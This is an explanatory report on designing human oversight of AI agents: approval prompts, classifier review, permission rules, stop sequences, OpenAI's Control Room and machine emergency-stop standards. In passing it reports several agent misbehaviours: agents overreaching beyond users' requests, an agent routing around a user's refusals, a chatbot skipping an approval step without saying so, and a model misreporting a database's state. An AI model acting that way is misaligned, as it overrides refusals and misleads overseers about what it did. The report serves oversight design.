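The aircraft had a system called MCAS, which tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. Pilots could counteract it with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor still gave a high reading, MCAS acted again five seconds later. To stop it for good, the crew had to move two cutout switches on the control stand.

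According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unintended movement of this kind and act immediately. Guidance from the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), allowed this assumption. Boeing tested pilots in a simulator by moving the tail as MCAS would have done, but it did not simulate the faulty sensor that could set MCAS off. In flight, that fault also made the control column shake to warn of a stall and triggered alerts that the speed and altitude readings disagreed, so pilots faced several problems at once instead of the one in the simulator, with no indication of which came first.

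Three crews responded to the fault in different ways. On the flight before the Indonesian crash, in the same aircraft, the crew countered several nose-down movements before the captain used the cutout switches. He switched the system back on, saw the problem return, cut it out again and flew on to the destination by hand. The next crew countered the system more than twenty times in six minutes, but the last few corrections were too small. The Ethiopian crew discussed the cutout switches after the second movement and used them soon afterwards. By then the aircraft was already trimmed nose-down, and cutting the power did not correct that, so the crew had to keep pulling back on the column. About half a minute before impact, the flight data suggest that the switches were no longer in the cutout position, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

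In the third case, the crew found the right control and it worked, but it left them with a dangerous aircraft and a demanding task. A person who stops an agent halfway through a job may likewise be left with a partly changed system, so the screen that confirms the stop should also show the system's current state.

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It asked that manufacturers consider every alert that could accompany a fault before assuming that pilots will respond immediately and correctly, and that they change the design, procedures or training where pilots might respond otherwise. It also asked for validated methods of testing such assumptions, and for cockpit systems that show pilots the most urgent action when several alerts appear together. FAA rules already required alerts to be intelligible even when several appeared at once, so the requirement alone had not been enough.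 Testing an agent's stop button with a volunteer who has been told to press it would be an equivalent mistake, because in an incident the same person may be dealing with a failing service, questions from three colleagues and other alerts on the screen.

### From pilots and drivers to users of agents

The findings on memory, attention and wording should carry over best, because they describe people in general and many come from volunteers with no special training. The durations carry over poorly because a driver is already facing the road with the wheel in reach, and knows roughly what to do when asked to take over. Someone who gets an alert about an agent may have to find a device, sign in and read a trace before they know whether anything is wrong.

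Practice probably helps people perform under pressure. In the simulator study by Chen and colleagues, more experienced pilots slowed down less after an unexpected event. *The impact of time pressure on decision-making and visual search characteristics* (2025) found that time pressure made both expert and novice basketball players less accurate, but the experts' accuracy fell less. A single earlier takeover made drivers a second faster. Most users of agents have never practised stopping one, so figures from professionals will tend to overstate how well these users would do.

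Few users of an agent fear for their lives, so the research on startle and severe stress may overstate what happens to them. Their more common problem is that they have stopped following the work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies older research on automation to this problem. The user is trying to get something done while also supervising the agent, which means judging each step and keeping track of the plan, the agent's current state and what it has already done. The agent produces material faster than anyone can review it. The paper also extends Bainbridge's point about fading skills to users of agents. It is a position paper based on studies of other automation and early reports from programmers, and it does not measure how long users take to step in.

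A designer who needs a number for "notice" or "understand" should therefore time the product's own users, including the slow ones and those who never respond. The 2.72 seconds from driving is closer to a minimum than an estimate, and it applies to someone already sitting at the controls.

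## When should an agent ask before it acts?

An approval prompt gives a person time to decide, because the agent waits for the answer. But every prompt takes some attention, and a busy agent may produce hundreds in a day. People stop reading closely after many harmless prompts, which researchers call approval fatigue. Designers therefore have to choose which actions need a person's approval, what that person will read, and what should check the other actions.

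### Ways of giving permission

| Form of permission | What the person decides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Per action | Whether this one step may go ahead | Most prompts are harmless, so attention fades |
| Per plan | Whether the proposed steps fit the goal | The plan leaves out whatever the agent has yet to find |
| Per session | Whether one kind of action may go ahead until the work ends | The permission can outlast the reason for it |
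| Standing rule | Whether to allow, ask about or forbid a kind of action from now on | The user writes the rule before seeing the cases |
| Sandbox | Which files and connections the agent can reach | It blocks some legitimate work and does not protect what is inside |
| Classifier review | Whether to let a model judge each action | The model makes mistakes that the user may not see |
| Staged changes | Whether to keep the agent's changes once it has finished | It works only for changes that software can hold back |

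Most products combine several of these. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 agent products in April 2026. Of these, 15 asked for approval of individual actions, 16 let users set boundaries such as permitted folders, and 14 accepted written rules. They also note that each click of the usual shortcut, an "always allow" button, widens what the agent may do, and that nothing later narrows it.

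A sandbox limits an agent's commands to certain files and network connections, and the agent doesn't need to ask for permission as long as its work stays inside. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports about coding agents that misused their access to files, or could have. In 41 of them, the sandbox suited the work badly. Some sandboxes blocked ordinary jobs such as running tests, and the harness then offered to rerun the command outside the sandbox. Repeated offers pushed people to turn the sandbox off. Even with the sandbox on, the agent can still ruin the files inside it, which are usually the ones the user cares about.

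In classifier review, a separate model decides whether an action can go ahead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one such system. The harness lets through read-only actions and edits inside the project folder, since the user can review and reverse those edits with version control. Most other actions go to the classifier, including shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's requests but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decision. A quick first check errs towards blocking, and a slower one reconsiders whatever the first flagged. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the harness refers the decision to the user.

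Anthropic made auto mode the default for Claude Code's individual and team plans in August 2026. It is now the default on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps, so people who have never written a program will also rely on it.

Users do not always know which form of permission they are getting. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that they tended to offer either frequent prompts or an automated reviewer that users could barely see or control. The Claude chatbot, when set to "Needs approval", sometimes created an email draft without asking and did not tell the user that it had skipped the question. Someone who relies on that setting may see no prompt and assume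 that the agent has done nothing.

### A dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest published test of whether people notice a bad request. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a study environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the study software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran even if the tester approved it.

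Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the command (13.6%). The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic's published counts show that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers allowed, and testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. By subtraction, both stopped 137 commands and both allowed 110.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
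| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers caught few of the commands that the classifier missed. In the "Classifier allowed" column, they refused only 6 of 116 commands, about 5%, compared with 15% of those the classifier blocked. Apparently the commands that were hard for the classifier were also hard for people. Requiring both to approve a command would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone.

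Testers' refusals also fell as sessions went on, from about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early to about 5% of those that came after fifty or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue could produce this pattern, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people. Those who reached fifty prompts may have approved commands more quickly from the start. Fatigue within the session also cannot explain why about five out of six testers approved a dangerous command near the beginning, though habits from earlier work with agents might.

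The study's limits could bias its results in either direction. Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command destroyed the files. Developers say elsewhere that they relax in a controlled environment, so 13.6% may understate how often people would refuse on a machine they cared about. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful.

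The 89% is also hard to judge without knowing how often the classifier would have blocked safe commands in the same sessions, since a classifier that blocked everything would score 100%. Anthropic doesn't give that figure for this study. In an earlier engineering article, it reported that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool requests by the company's own staff. That rate would be tolerable, because the agent usually tries another way when it is blocked. But the figure comes from an earlier version of the classifier and from people whose work may not resemble a customer's.

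The same article reports that the classifier did worse at catching overreach, missing 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee asked for. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from a tenth to nearly a third.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, independent programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not make them safe. But he notes that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have run, and he wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim that auto mode also resists malicious instructions planted in the material an agent reads.

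Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from customers who had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded how severe the harm in each session was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, at least as severe as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

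The comparison agrees with the experiment but is weaker evidence. The rates cover only flagged sessions, so if auto mode produced many mild flags, its percentage would be lower even with the same number of disasters. Users also chose their own mode, and people with riskier work may have preferred to approve actions themselves.

### What people do with prompts in ordinary work

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. The rate alone is weak evidence of careless review, since most of the commands are safe and a careful reader would approve them too. Users' settings are better evidence of how much they review. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow nearly any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks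 turned off. Without a classifier, these users' commands would usually run unreviewed.

Zhong and colleagues found that the user's review, or the lack of it, contributed to 105 of the 290 publicly reported cases of lost or damaged files. In 80 the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt did not give enough information to judge by (some cases involved both). People post about disasters and not about prompts that worked, so these numbers don't measure how often approval fails. They do suggest that too many prompts and unclear prompts are separate problems, and that showing fewer prompts will not make them clearer.

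Developers' own accounts suggest that they pay closer attention to some permission requests than to others. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 practitioners and a survey of 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. If people skim until something looks risky, a risky request needs to look different from a routine one.

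Developers who review an agent's code carefully do not necessarily review its actions as carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes, 61% still often approve at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference too small to mean much. This is a serious problem because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any sign in the finished code.

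Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% said they often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. Some other difference between the groups probably explains it, since hearing about incidents is unlikely to make people careless. Still, the result gives little support to the idea that a warning or a training video will make people read prompts. Both surveys rely on self-reports, so the true figures may be worse.

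### Rules that put off the decision

If people tire of deciding case by case, they could decide once and let the harness apply the rule. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this in a preregistered experiment, with the hypotheses and analysis set before data collection. Each of the 113 participants, none of whom had a professional software background, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions involving email, a trip and some purchases. The assigned tasks required eleven of these actions. The other seven, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or posting publicly that the user was travelling, went beyond the tasks.

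One group of participants approved or denied every action. In a second group, a model let some actions through and referred the rest to the participant. The third group first wrote standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

The people who wrote rules blocked the smallest share of unrequested actions, about 40%, compared with about 60% for those who decided every action. The adjusted difference was 20.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The difference between the rule writers and the group with the automated reviewer was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

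The main reason is that participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and they tended to say yes when asked. They approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went through in this group. Even for private information, 23 of 35 people chose "ask", although "never" would have blocked every unrequested action and no useful ones. They could not have known that in advance, so the choice was reasonable, but it didn't protect them.

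People with rules approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40% for people who reviewed every action by hand. Having written rules may have made them feel that the dangerous cases were already covered, but Yan did not test this. The two groups also answered slightly different sets of prompts, because the rule-writers saw only the actions they had marked "ask". All three groups felt about equally in control.

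In the group with the automated reviewer, the model referred all seven unrequested actions to the participant and raised three false alarms about actions that the tasks required. Participants then approved 46% of the unrequested actions. These findings, which Anthropic's study could not provide, suggest that a reviewer may stop far fewer unrequested actions by asking a tired or trusting person than by blocking the action and making the agent find another way.

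The experiment lasted about eleven minutes, participants did not risk their own money or mail, and the four categories were coarse. A rule such as "never send anything to people I have not written to before" might have settled more cases than a single rule for all outgoing messages. Yan recommends that an interface show people what "ask" commits them to, with examples of the requests they would have to answer and an estimate of how many. It could also detect repeated approvals and propose a narrower rule for the user to confirm. Salerno and colleagues caution that repeated clicks on "allow" may reflect fatigue or a deadline, so software should not treat them as consent to the next request.

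### What a useful prompt shows

People in Yan's experiment who decided on every action refused about 60% of the bad ones, while Anthropic's testers refused 13.6%. The studies aren't directly comparable because they differed in their participants, tasks, number of prompts and share of bad requests. They also differed in how the prompts described actions, which designers can control. Yan's prompts used plain words and gave the recipient, amount or data involved, while Anthropic's testers judged commands.

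A command is a poor description of what will happen. Zhong and colleagues reproduce an approval prompt from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, after a user asked it to replace one word in a file just outside the project folder. The prompt showed a one-line script that checked that the file existed, prepared an error message in case it did not, edited the file with a tool called `sed`, and searched the result. One option was to approve the script and stop being asked about `sed -i`, which overwrites files. By choosing it, a user who wanted to change one word could have let the agent overwrite other files with `sed -i` without asking.

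The same request could read:

> Change a file outside your project folder?
>
> What will change: in /home/user/foo, "hello" becomes "replaced" in 1 place.
>
> Can you undo it? Yes. The old version will be kept for 7 days.
>
> What you are approving: this change, once.
>
> Allow this change | Refuse this change | Refuse, and leave all files outside the project alone

The heading shows the action's reach because the file's location is the only unusual part of the request. The next line shows the effect. The harness could work this out by running the command on a copy of the file and comparing the two versions, which is safer than asking the agent to describe its own action. The line about undoing is true only if the harness saves the old file first, so a team that includes this line has to build that recovery step. The exact command can go behind a "details" link.

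The two refusals are based on a suggestion from Salerno and colleagues. One of their interviewees refused several requests, and the agent then stopped asking and continued by another route. The interviewee could not tell whether the new route respected the refusals. Someone who denies a request may mean "not with that tool" or "not at all", and a single "Deny" button does not distinguish between them. The harness would have to enforce the wider refusal, for example by removing access to those files for the rest of the session.

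Some effects are impossible to state in advance. Zhong and colleagues point out that a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script does. An accurate prompt would have to list the effects as unknown. It may be better to let the agent run the command and ask the user afterwards whether to keep the changes. The file system they built, YoloFS, holds an agent's changes in a separate layer and at the end shows the user which files the agent has added, altered, renamed or deleted. The real files stay as they were until the user accepts the changes, and the agent cannot accept them on the user's behalf. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded as often as usual, and users had fewer questions to answer. This approach does not help with an email or a payment. It also does not help with a secret that the agent has already read, so YoloFS still prompts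 the user before the agent opens sensitive files.

A prompt about one step can also hide the combined effect of several steps. Suppose an agent copies a customer list into a file called "notes" in the morning, and in the afternoon asks to attach "notes" to an email. Each action looks harmless by itself. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) compares four interfaces, one of which links the earlier actions to the current request and states their combined consequence. A chronological list of the day's actions would contain the same facts, but a hurried reader would have to make the connection alone.

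### Previews and levels of autonomy

People seem to engage more with plans than with single actions. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they are shown and 3% of the permission prompts. Some of that gap is unrelated to safety, since people may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach. Still, people who reject plans that often are probably reading them. Users are also well placed to judge whether a plan is what they wanted.

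In *Designing For Agentic AI*, Yocco calls this kind of prompt an intent preview. In one example, a travel assistant notices a cancelled flight and lists four steps in order: cancel the old booking, take a seat on a named 2:30 PM flight, tell the hotel about the late arrival, and email the new itinerary to the traveller and a named colleague. The traveller can proceed, edit the plan, or handle everything personally. The edit option is valuable because most plans are partly right, and without it a traveller who dislikes only the last step has to accept the email or lose the seat.

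Yocco considers a preview essential when an action is irreversible or hard to undo, involves any amount of money, or shares information with other people or systems. The article is a practitioner's guide, and its numerical targets are benchmarks to adjust, not experimental results.

Even after the user approves a plan, the harness should ask again before the agent does anything consequential that the plan did not mention. In the survey of developers by Wu and colleagues, 59% of those who had stepped in because an agent changed too much wanted it to check in when it departed from the plan, compared with 34% of the others.

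Yocco's other pattern for this stage is the autonomy dial, a setting with four positions that the user chooses separately for each kind of task:

- Observe and suggest: the agent points out problems and opportunities but proposes no plan.
- Plan and propose: the agent makes plans, and the user reviews every one before anything happens.
- Act with confirmation: the agent prepares familiar actions and waits for a final yes or no.
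- Act autonomously: the agent carries out tasks that the user has approved in advance and reports afterwards.

The dial is easy to understand, and it lets a cautious user start low. Its weakest position is the third, "act with confirmation", because it produces prompts about familiar actions, which people are most likely to approve without checking, even though it seems like a sensible middle, as "ask" did in Yan's experiment. The dial is also set by task, while the danger often depends on the step. Tidying a mailbox, for example, includes harmless steps such as adding labels, but also permanent deletion. Yocco's advice can also conflict, since it requires a preview for any financial transaction, yet the example for the top position is an agent that disputes charges under $50 on its own. A product needs to settle such conflicts before its users encounter them. The simplest way is to keep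 a short list of actions that always require a person's approval, whatever the dial setting.

### Which actions should wait for a person

There is a strong case for leaving most decisions to a classifier. It blocked dangerous commands far more often than people did, its rate did not fall during long sessions, and many users have already turned their approval prompts off. One interviewee told Salerno and colleagues that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of using an agent. Someone who feels this way is unlikely to read the next prompt carefully, so their approval adds little human judgement.

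The case for asking people is that only the user knows what the user meant. Wang, Li and Tian make this argument, and note that instructions such as "fix this bug" leave most of that meaning out. Their observation that no product trusted a model alone to judge whether an action was safe is no longer true, but Anthropic's own analysis supports their argument about intent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, when a user said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), the classifier took this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. A short question would have settled what the user meant. Neither experiment tested this advantage of asking people, because the participants were working on somebody else's tasks.

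Letting through one dangerous command in nine is also a lot when nobody can reverse the action. Anthropic still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. Wu and colleagues found that 65% of developers want an agent to check in before it changes critical, production or security-sensitive code.

An agent can take reversible actions without asking, preferably with a record and a way to undo them. For some of these, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel. A person should decide about a few rare actions with permanent effects, such as destroying the last copy of something, moving a large sum, or publishing in the user's name. A classifier can judge the many remaining actions.

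The harness should recognise those actions by a fixed rule wherever it can. If the classifier decides when to ask, nobody will be asked about dangerous actions that it mistakes for safe ones. For a few actions, even a prompt may be too weak. Anthropic's classifier is meant never to approve sending secrets or code to outside parties, so a user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. One developer in the interviews had independently reached the same rule for deletions, preferring to do justified ones by hand.

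Making prompts rare will probably help, but Anthropic's early-session figure suggests the benefit may be limited. The few remaining prompts should look unlike anything else on the screen and state the permanent effect first. It would also be wise to keep a backup or delay the action, as Railway now does for deleted volumes, since some people will still approve the wrong thing.

The design also has to cover what happens when nobody answers a request for approval. For the mailbox owner, the agent might label and archive freely, with a classifier checking anything unusual, but wait for her approval before permanently deleting a message. If the request arrives while she is asleep, the harness should let it expire, leave the messages where they are, and let the agent continue labelling.

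## What must happen when someone presses stop?

"Stop" can mean several things, and each needs its own control. A mailbox owner who taps a stop button may want the agent to wait while she checks something, or to carry on but leave the school's messages alone. She may also want to end the job for good, lock the agent out of her account, or get her deleted messages back.

### Five controls

| Control | What it does | What it leaves alone | When to use it |
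|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Holds back new actions and keeps the agent's place in the task | The agent's access, and actions in progress | Something looks odd and the person needs time to look |
| Redirect | Changes the goal or the limits | The rest of the task | The person knows what is wrong and the rest of the work is sound |
| Stop | Ends the run until someone deliberately restarts it | Completed actions, and any that another system will not cancel | The task is wrong, or the person no longer trusts the run |
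| Withdrawal of access | Cancels the passwords, tokens and sessions that the agent uses | Requests that other systems have already accepted | The stop has not worked, or nobody knows what else the agent has started |
| Undo | Reverses completed actions | Anything that nobody prepared a way to reverse | The agent has stopped and the person knows what it changed |

It is also safer to pause an agent, change its instruction and then resume it than to redirect it while it is running, because it may finish another step before the model receives the new instruction.

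Undo comes last. If the owner restores her newsletters while the agent is still clearing out the inbox, the agent may delete them again.

Withdrawing access works even when the agent's own software has hung, but it can break other things. If an agent shares an access token with the program that makes the nightly backups, cancelling the token stops the backups too. Each agent should have its own credentials, so someone can cancel them without wondering what else will fail.

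*Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) argues, as Wang and colleagues do, for controls between letting a system run and shutting it down. Herrmann ranks these controls in six levels by how much planning they demand. Interrupting the system is the easiest, because the person mainly has to watch and decide when to resume. Taking over by hand is harder, changing the system's rules is harder still, and managing side effects across several connected processes is the hardest. The ranking comes from a psychological theory of how people regulate their actions, and nobody has measured it. Still, it is another reason to put the pause control within easy reach of someone under pressure.

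A paused agent should stay paused until a person resumes it, and the system should send a reminder if the pause seems forgotten. Herrmann proposes a timed pause for a different problem. Some truck drivers switch off an automatic brake assistant because it reacts to cars joining the highway, then forget to switch it on again. Herrmann's button suspends the assistant for a preset time, then turns it back on. That suits a brake assistant because the truck is safer with it running. A timer is a poor fit for an agent because the danger usually comes from the agent running, and the timer could restart the deletions while the owner is still reading the trace.

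### The stop sequence

For a stop to work, the order has to reach every place from which the agent can still cause an effect. In outline, for a run called R:

```
When a person orders a stop of run R:

  1. Record "R is stopped" in a separate stop service.
     Show "Stopping".
  2. Refuse every new action from R.
  3. Refuse every new action from R's sub-agents
     and scheduled jobs.
  4. For each action in progress:
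       ask the outside system to cancel it;
       mark it cancelled, completed, not cancellable,
       or no answer.
  5. Withdraw R's credentials.
  6. Save the conversation, the plan and the list of actions.
  7. Show what has stopped, what has not, and what is unknown.
     Keep checking the unresolved actions.

R runs again only if a person chooses "Restart".
```

The first step is to send the stop order outside the conversation, so that stopping does not depend on the model, as it did with Yue's typed messages. A stop service, which is a small separate program, keeps a list of stopped runs. The harness, or a gateway between the agent and its tools, checks the list before every action and refuses anything from a stopped run, whatever the model has written.

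Refusing new actions includes refusing those still in a queue. For example, the model may have requested twenty actions in one reply, and the harness may have carried out only six when someone presses stop. Some software also retries failed requests later, and each retry counts as a new action.

An agent may be idle while the sub-agents it started keep working, so halting only that agent would not stop the work. If every sub-agent and scheduled job carries the original run's identifier, one entry in the stop service applies to all of them. A sub-agent on another company's machine may not respond, in which case the screen should show it as still running.

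The harness can't stop an action already in progress in another system; it can only ask that system to cancel. If the connection drops just after the agent sends a payment, nobody on the agent's side knows whether the bank received it, so the sequence includes "no answer" as a separate result. Putting a unique reference on each payment lets the harness ask the bank later what happened to it. It also lets the bank recognise a repeat, so that a restarted agent doesn't pay the same invoice twice.

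How complete this list can be depends on how the agent acts. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents that operate ordinary software and points out that two sets of actions can look equally capable yet differ in how much damage they can do and how easily people can reverse it. A log of mouse clicks may show only the coordinates where the agent clicked. A command or a request to another program's interface often leaves a record that someone can check, but it does more at once, so a mistake does more damage.

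The order of steps four and five matters because cancelling a payment may require access to the account. It is better to give the stop service its own credentials, which can look up and cancel actions but not start them. The harness can then withdraw the agent's credentials immediately. Some services accept a withdrawn access token until it expires, so the harness should confirm that the token no longer works before reporting that access has ended.

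A person who takes over needs the saved list of actions, with their references, to work out how far the agent got. A restarted agent needs the saved reason for the stop, or it may attempt the task the same way again.

The screen should show "Stopping" until the stop service confirms the order, and only then "Stopped". If no confirmation arrives within a few seconds, the screen should offer the next control, which withdraws the agent's access. If the screen changed to "Stopped" as soon as someone tapped the button, it would show only that the button had been tapped.

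### OpenAI's central halt system

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central service that tracks every research job using the company's models, including training and evaluation runs. The service halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause it.

Each job receives an identifier when it starts and attaches it to every request for model output. Before answering a request, the inference engine, the software that runs the model, checks whether Control Room allows it. After a stop order, Control Room refuses every new request with that job's identifier, whichever engine or model the job tries to use. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that OpenAI considered the jobs' own code a poor place for a critical protection because researchers write that code and change it often. Far fewer programs provide the model's output, and every job depends on them.

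If Control Room goes down, the engines reject all requests until it is running again, which engineers call failing closed. This halts research, but it also prevents any job from continuing without a working stop control. A company could accept the same rule for an agent that files invoices, but if an agent that answers a hospital's telephones failed closed, it would cause harm unless staff were ready to take the calls.

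The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from caching. The system stores permissions briefly to handle the volume of requests, so an engine can act on a permission that Control Room has since withdrawn. OpenAI says it is working to reduce the delay to zero.

The figure counts from when Control Room receives the order, so it excludes the time a monitor or a person takes to notice a problem and decide to stop, which can be by far the longest part. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* describes a training run in September that should have stopped automatically, but that staff ended by hand two and a half hours later.

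The figure also applies only to model output. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026), the job's own code keeps running after the stop, although it can get nothing more from the model. Refusing further output cannot recall a command the code has already received or a request another system has already accepted. Control Room carries out the first three steps of the stop sequence, and something else has to deal with actions in progress and credentials.

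The figure also does not apply to the models that customers use. OpenAI says it can take those down quickly by other means, but Diario TI notes that the company does not say how long this takes. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* adds that the company has not published how often it has used Control Room or how often a false alert has ended a job. Those numbers would help other designers decide how readily a monitor should stop an agent without asking anyone.

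Whether 35 seconds is fast enough depends on what the agent can reach. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection, so that if one fails, others limit the damage. The company now trains its frontier models without live internet access, which restricts what a job can do to anyone else in half a minute. The mailbox agent has no such restriction. At 2.5 permanent deletions a second, it would delete another 87 messages during a 35-second delay. A product with one user and one agent handles much less traffic, so its harness can probably check for a stop order before every action.

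### Forty payments

Suppose an office manager asks an agent to pay 40 suppliers a total of $93,000. Partway through, she notices that some of the amounts look wrong and presses stop. By then 25 payments have settled, 10 are pending at the bank, and 5 are still waiting in the harness. The screen could read:

> The agent has stopped. It cannot start any more payments.
>
> Still with the bank: 10 payments, $22,500. These may go through. We asked the bank to cancel them at 2:32 pm and are waiting for an answer.
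>
> Already paid: 25 payments, $61,400. Stopping the agent does not bring this money back.
>
> Not sent: 5 payments, $9,100. These will not go out.
>
> Do not pay the 10 pending suppliers again until the bank answers.
>
> Call the bank | See the 10 pending payments | See all 40

The pending payments come first because they are the only ones with a deadline. A phone call in the next few minutes might save some of the $22,500. The manager can review the five unsent payments tomorrow, and the suppliers who have already been paid will still have the money in an hour.

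Two minutes later, the bank has cancelled six of the ten payments ($13,200), refused to cancel three ($7,100), and not replied about one ($2,200). The screen should then show 28 payments that have gone through or will ($68,500), 11 that will not ($22,300), and one whose outcome is unknown ($2,200). These still add up to 40 payments and $93,000, so the manager can see that every payment is accounted for.

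Shorter messages would mislead her. "All payments stopped" is false for at least the 25 that settled. "35 of 40 payments processed" groups the ten pending payments with the settled ones, so she has no reason to call the bank. A plain "Stopped" with a green tick leaves her to guess, and if she assumes the pending payments failed, she may send them again by hand and pay several suppliers twice.

The information has to come from the bank and the harness's own records, not from the model, which gave Lemkin a wrong answer about his database.

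### What machine makers require of an emergency stop

Factories faced much of this problem long before software did. The international standard ISO 13850 sets out principles for a machine's emergency stop, usually a red button on a yellow background. One human action must be enough to trigger it. It must always be available and override every other function in every operating mode, without disabling features that protect people, such as those for freeing someone who is trapped. Once pressed, the button latches, so it stays in and the machine stays stopped until someone resets the button by hand. The reset only makes a restart possible, and someone must then start the machine as a separate act.

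Latching is easy to overlook in software. Many servers run a program that restarts anything that has crashed, and it will also restart an agent that someone has just killed because it treats the kill as a crash. A job scheduled for seven the next morning or a colleague typing into the same conversation can also start the agent again. The record in the stop service provides the latch, as long as every way of starting the agent checks that record first.

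Under the same standard, designers should make clear which machines each button stops. If someone is running four agents, a button labelled "Stop" doesn't show which of them it will stop. "Stop the invoice agent" and "Stop all four agents" are longer labels, but they make this clear. Just as a machine's protections must keep working after an emergency stop, stopping an agent should never turn off the logs, the backups or the means of undoing its work.

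A second standard, IEC 60204-1, covers the electrical equipment of machines and defines three categories of stop. Category 0 removes the power immediately. Category 1 removes the power only after using it to bring the machine to a controlled halt. Category 2 also brings the machine to a controlled halt but leaves the power on. An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1.

An agent's nearest equivalent of power is its access to other systems. Killing the agent and cancelling its credentials at once resembles a category 0 stop. A pause resembles category 2, because the agent keeps its access and could act again at any moment. By the standard's logic, a pause is useful but cannot be the only stop control.

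Category 1 exists because an abrupt halt can be dangerous. A heavy drum that loses power may spin for minutes, but its motor could brake it in seconds. Stopping an agent instantly can also leave things in a bad state, such as a website still offline for an update or a company's customer records split between two databases partway through a move.

For such tasks, the harness should finish or reverse the current step within a fixed time and then withdraw access. Without a time limit, the task could continue after someone presses stop. Designers have to decide in advance which steps to finish or reverse, since a person handling an incident can't be expected to know. They should also write the closing procedure as ordinary software, because the model may be the part that has gone wrong, and using it to close the task would give it more chances to act. The screen might show "Putting the website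 back online, 20 seconds at most", with a button to halt immediately.

Designers also worry about people pressing stop by accident. ISO 13850 allows protection against this, such as a raised collar around the button, provided it does not get in the way of someone who needs to press it. The usual software guard, an "Are you sure?" box, does get in the way, because the agent keeps working while the person reads it and the mailbox owner loses two or three messages every second. It is better to stop first and ask afterwards. The harness has saved the agent's place, so someone who pressed stop by mistake can restart the run and lose very little. Confirmation makes more sense for choices that are hard to reverse, such as discarding the saved work.

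ISO 13850 treats the emergency stop as an addition to other safeguards, never a replacement. A saw needs a blade guard however good its stop button is. Likewise, an agent that can delete a database needs a limit on deletion as well as a stop button.

### Herrmann's seven requirements

The machine standards deal with ending an operation. Herrmann's requirements deal with stepping in and handing control back. There are seven, given here with examples for agents:

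- People can get the information they need to decide whether to intervene and what the effect will be, without having to remember the system's earlier state. A pause screen could show the original task and the last few changes.
- Everyone affected can tell when an intervention begins and ends, and who is in control. A colleague who opens a shared mailbox should see that the agent is on hold and who paused it.
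- The controls are quick to reach and easy to use, like an emergency stop.
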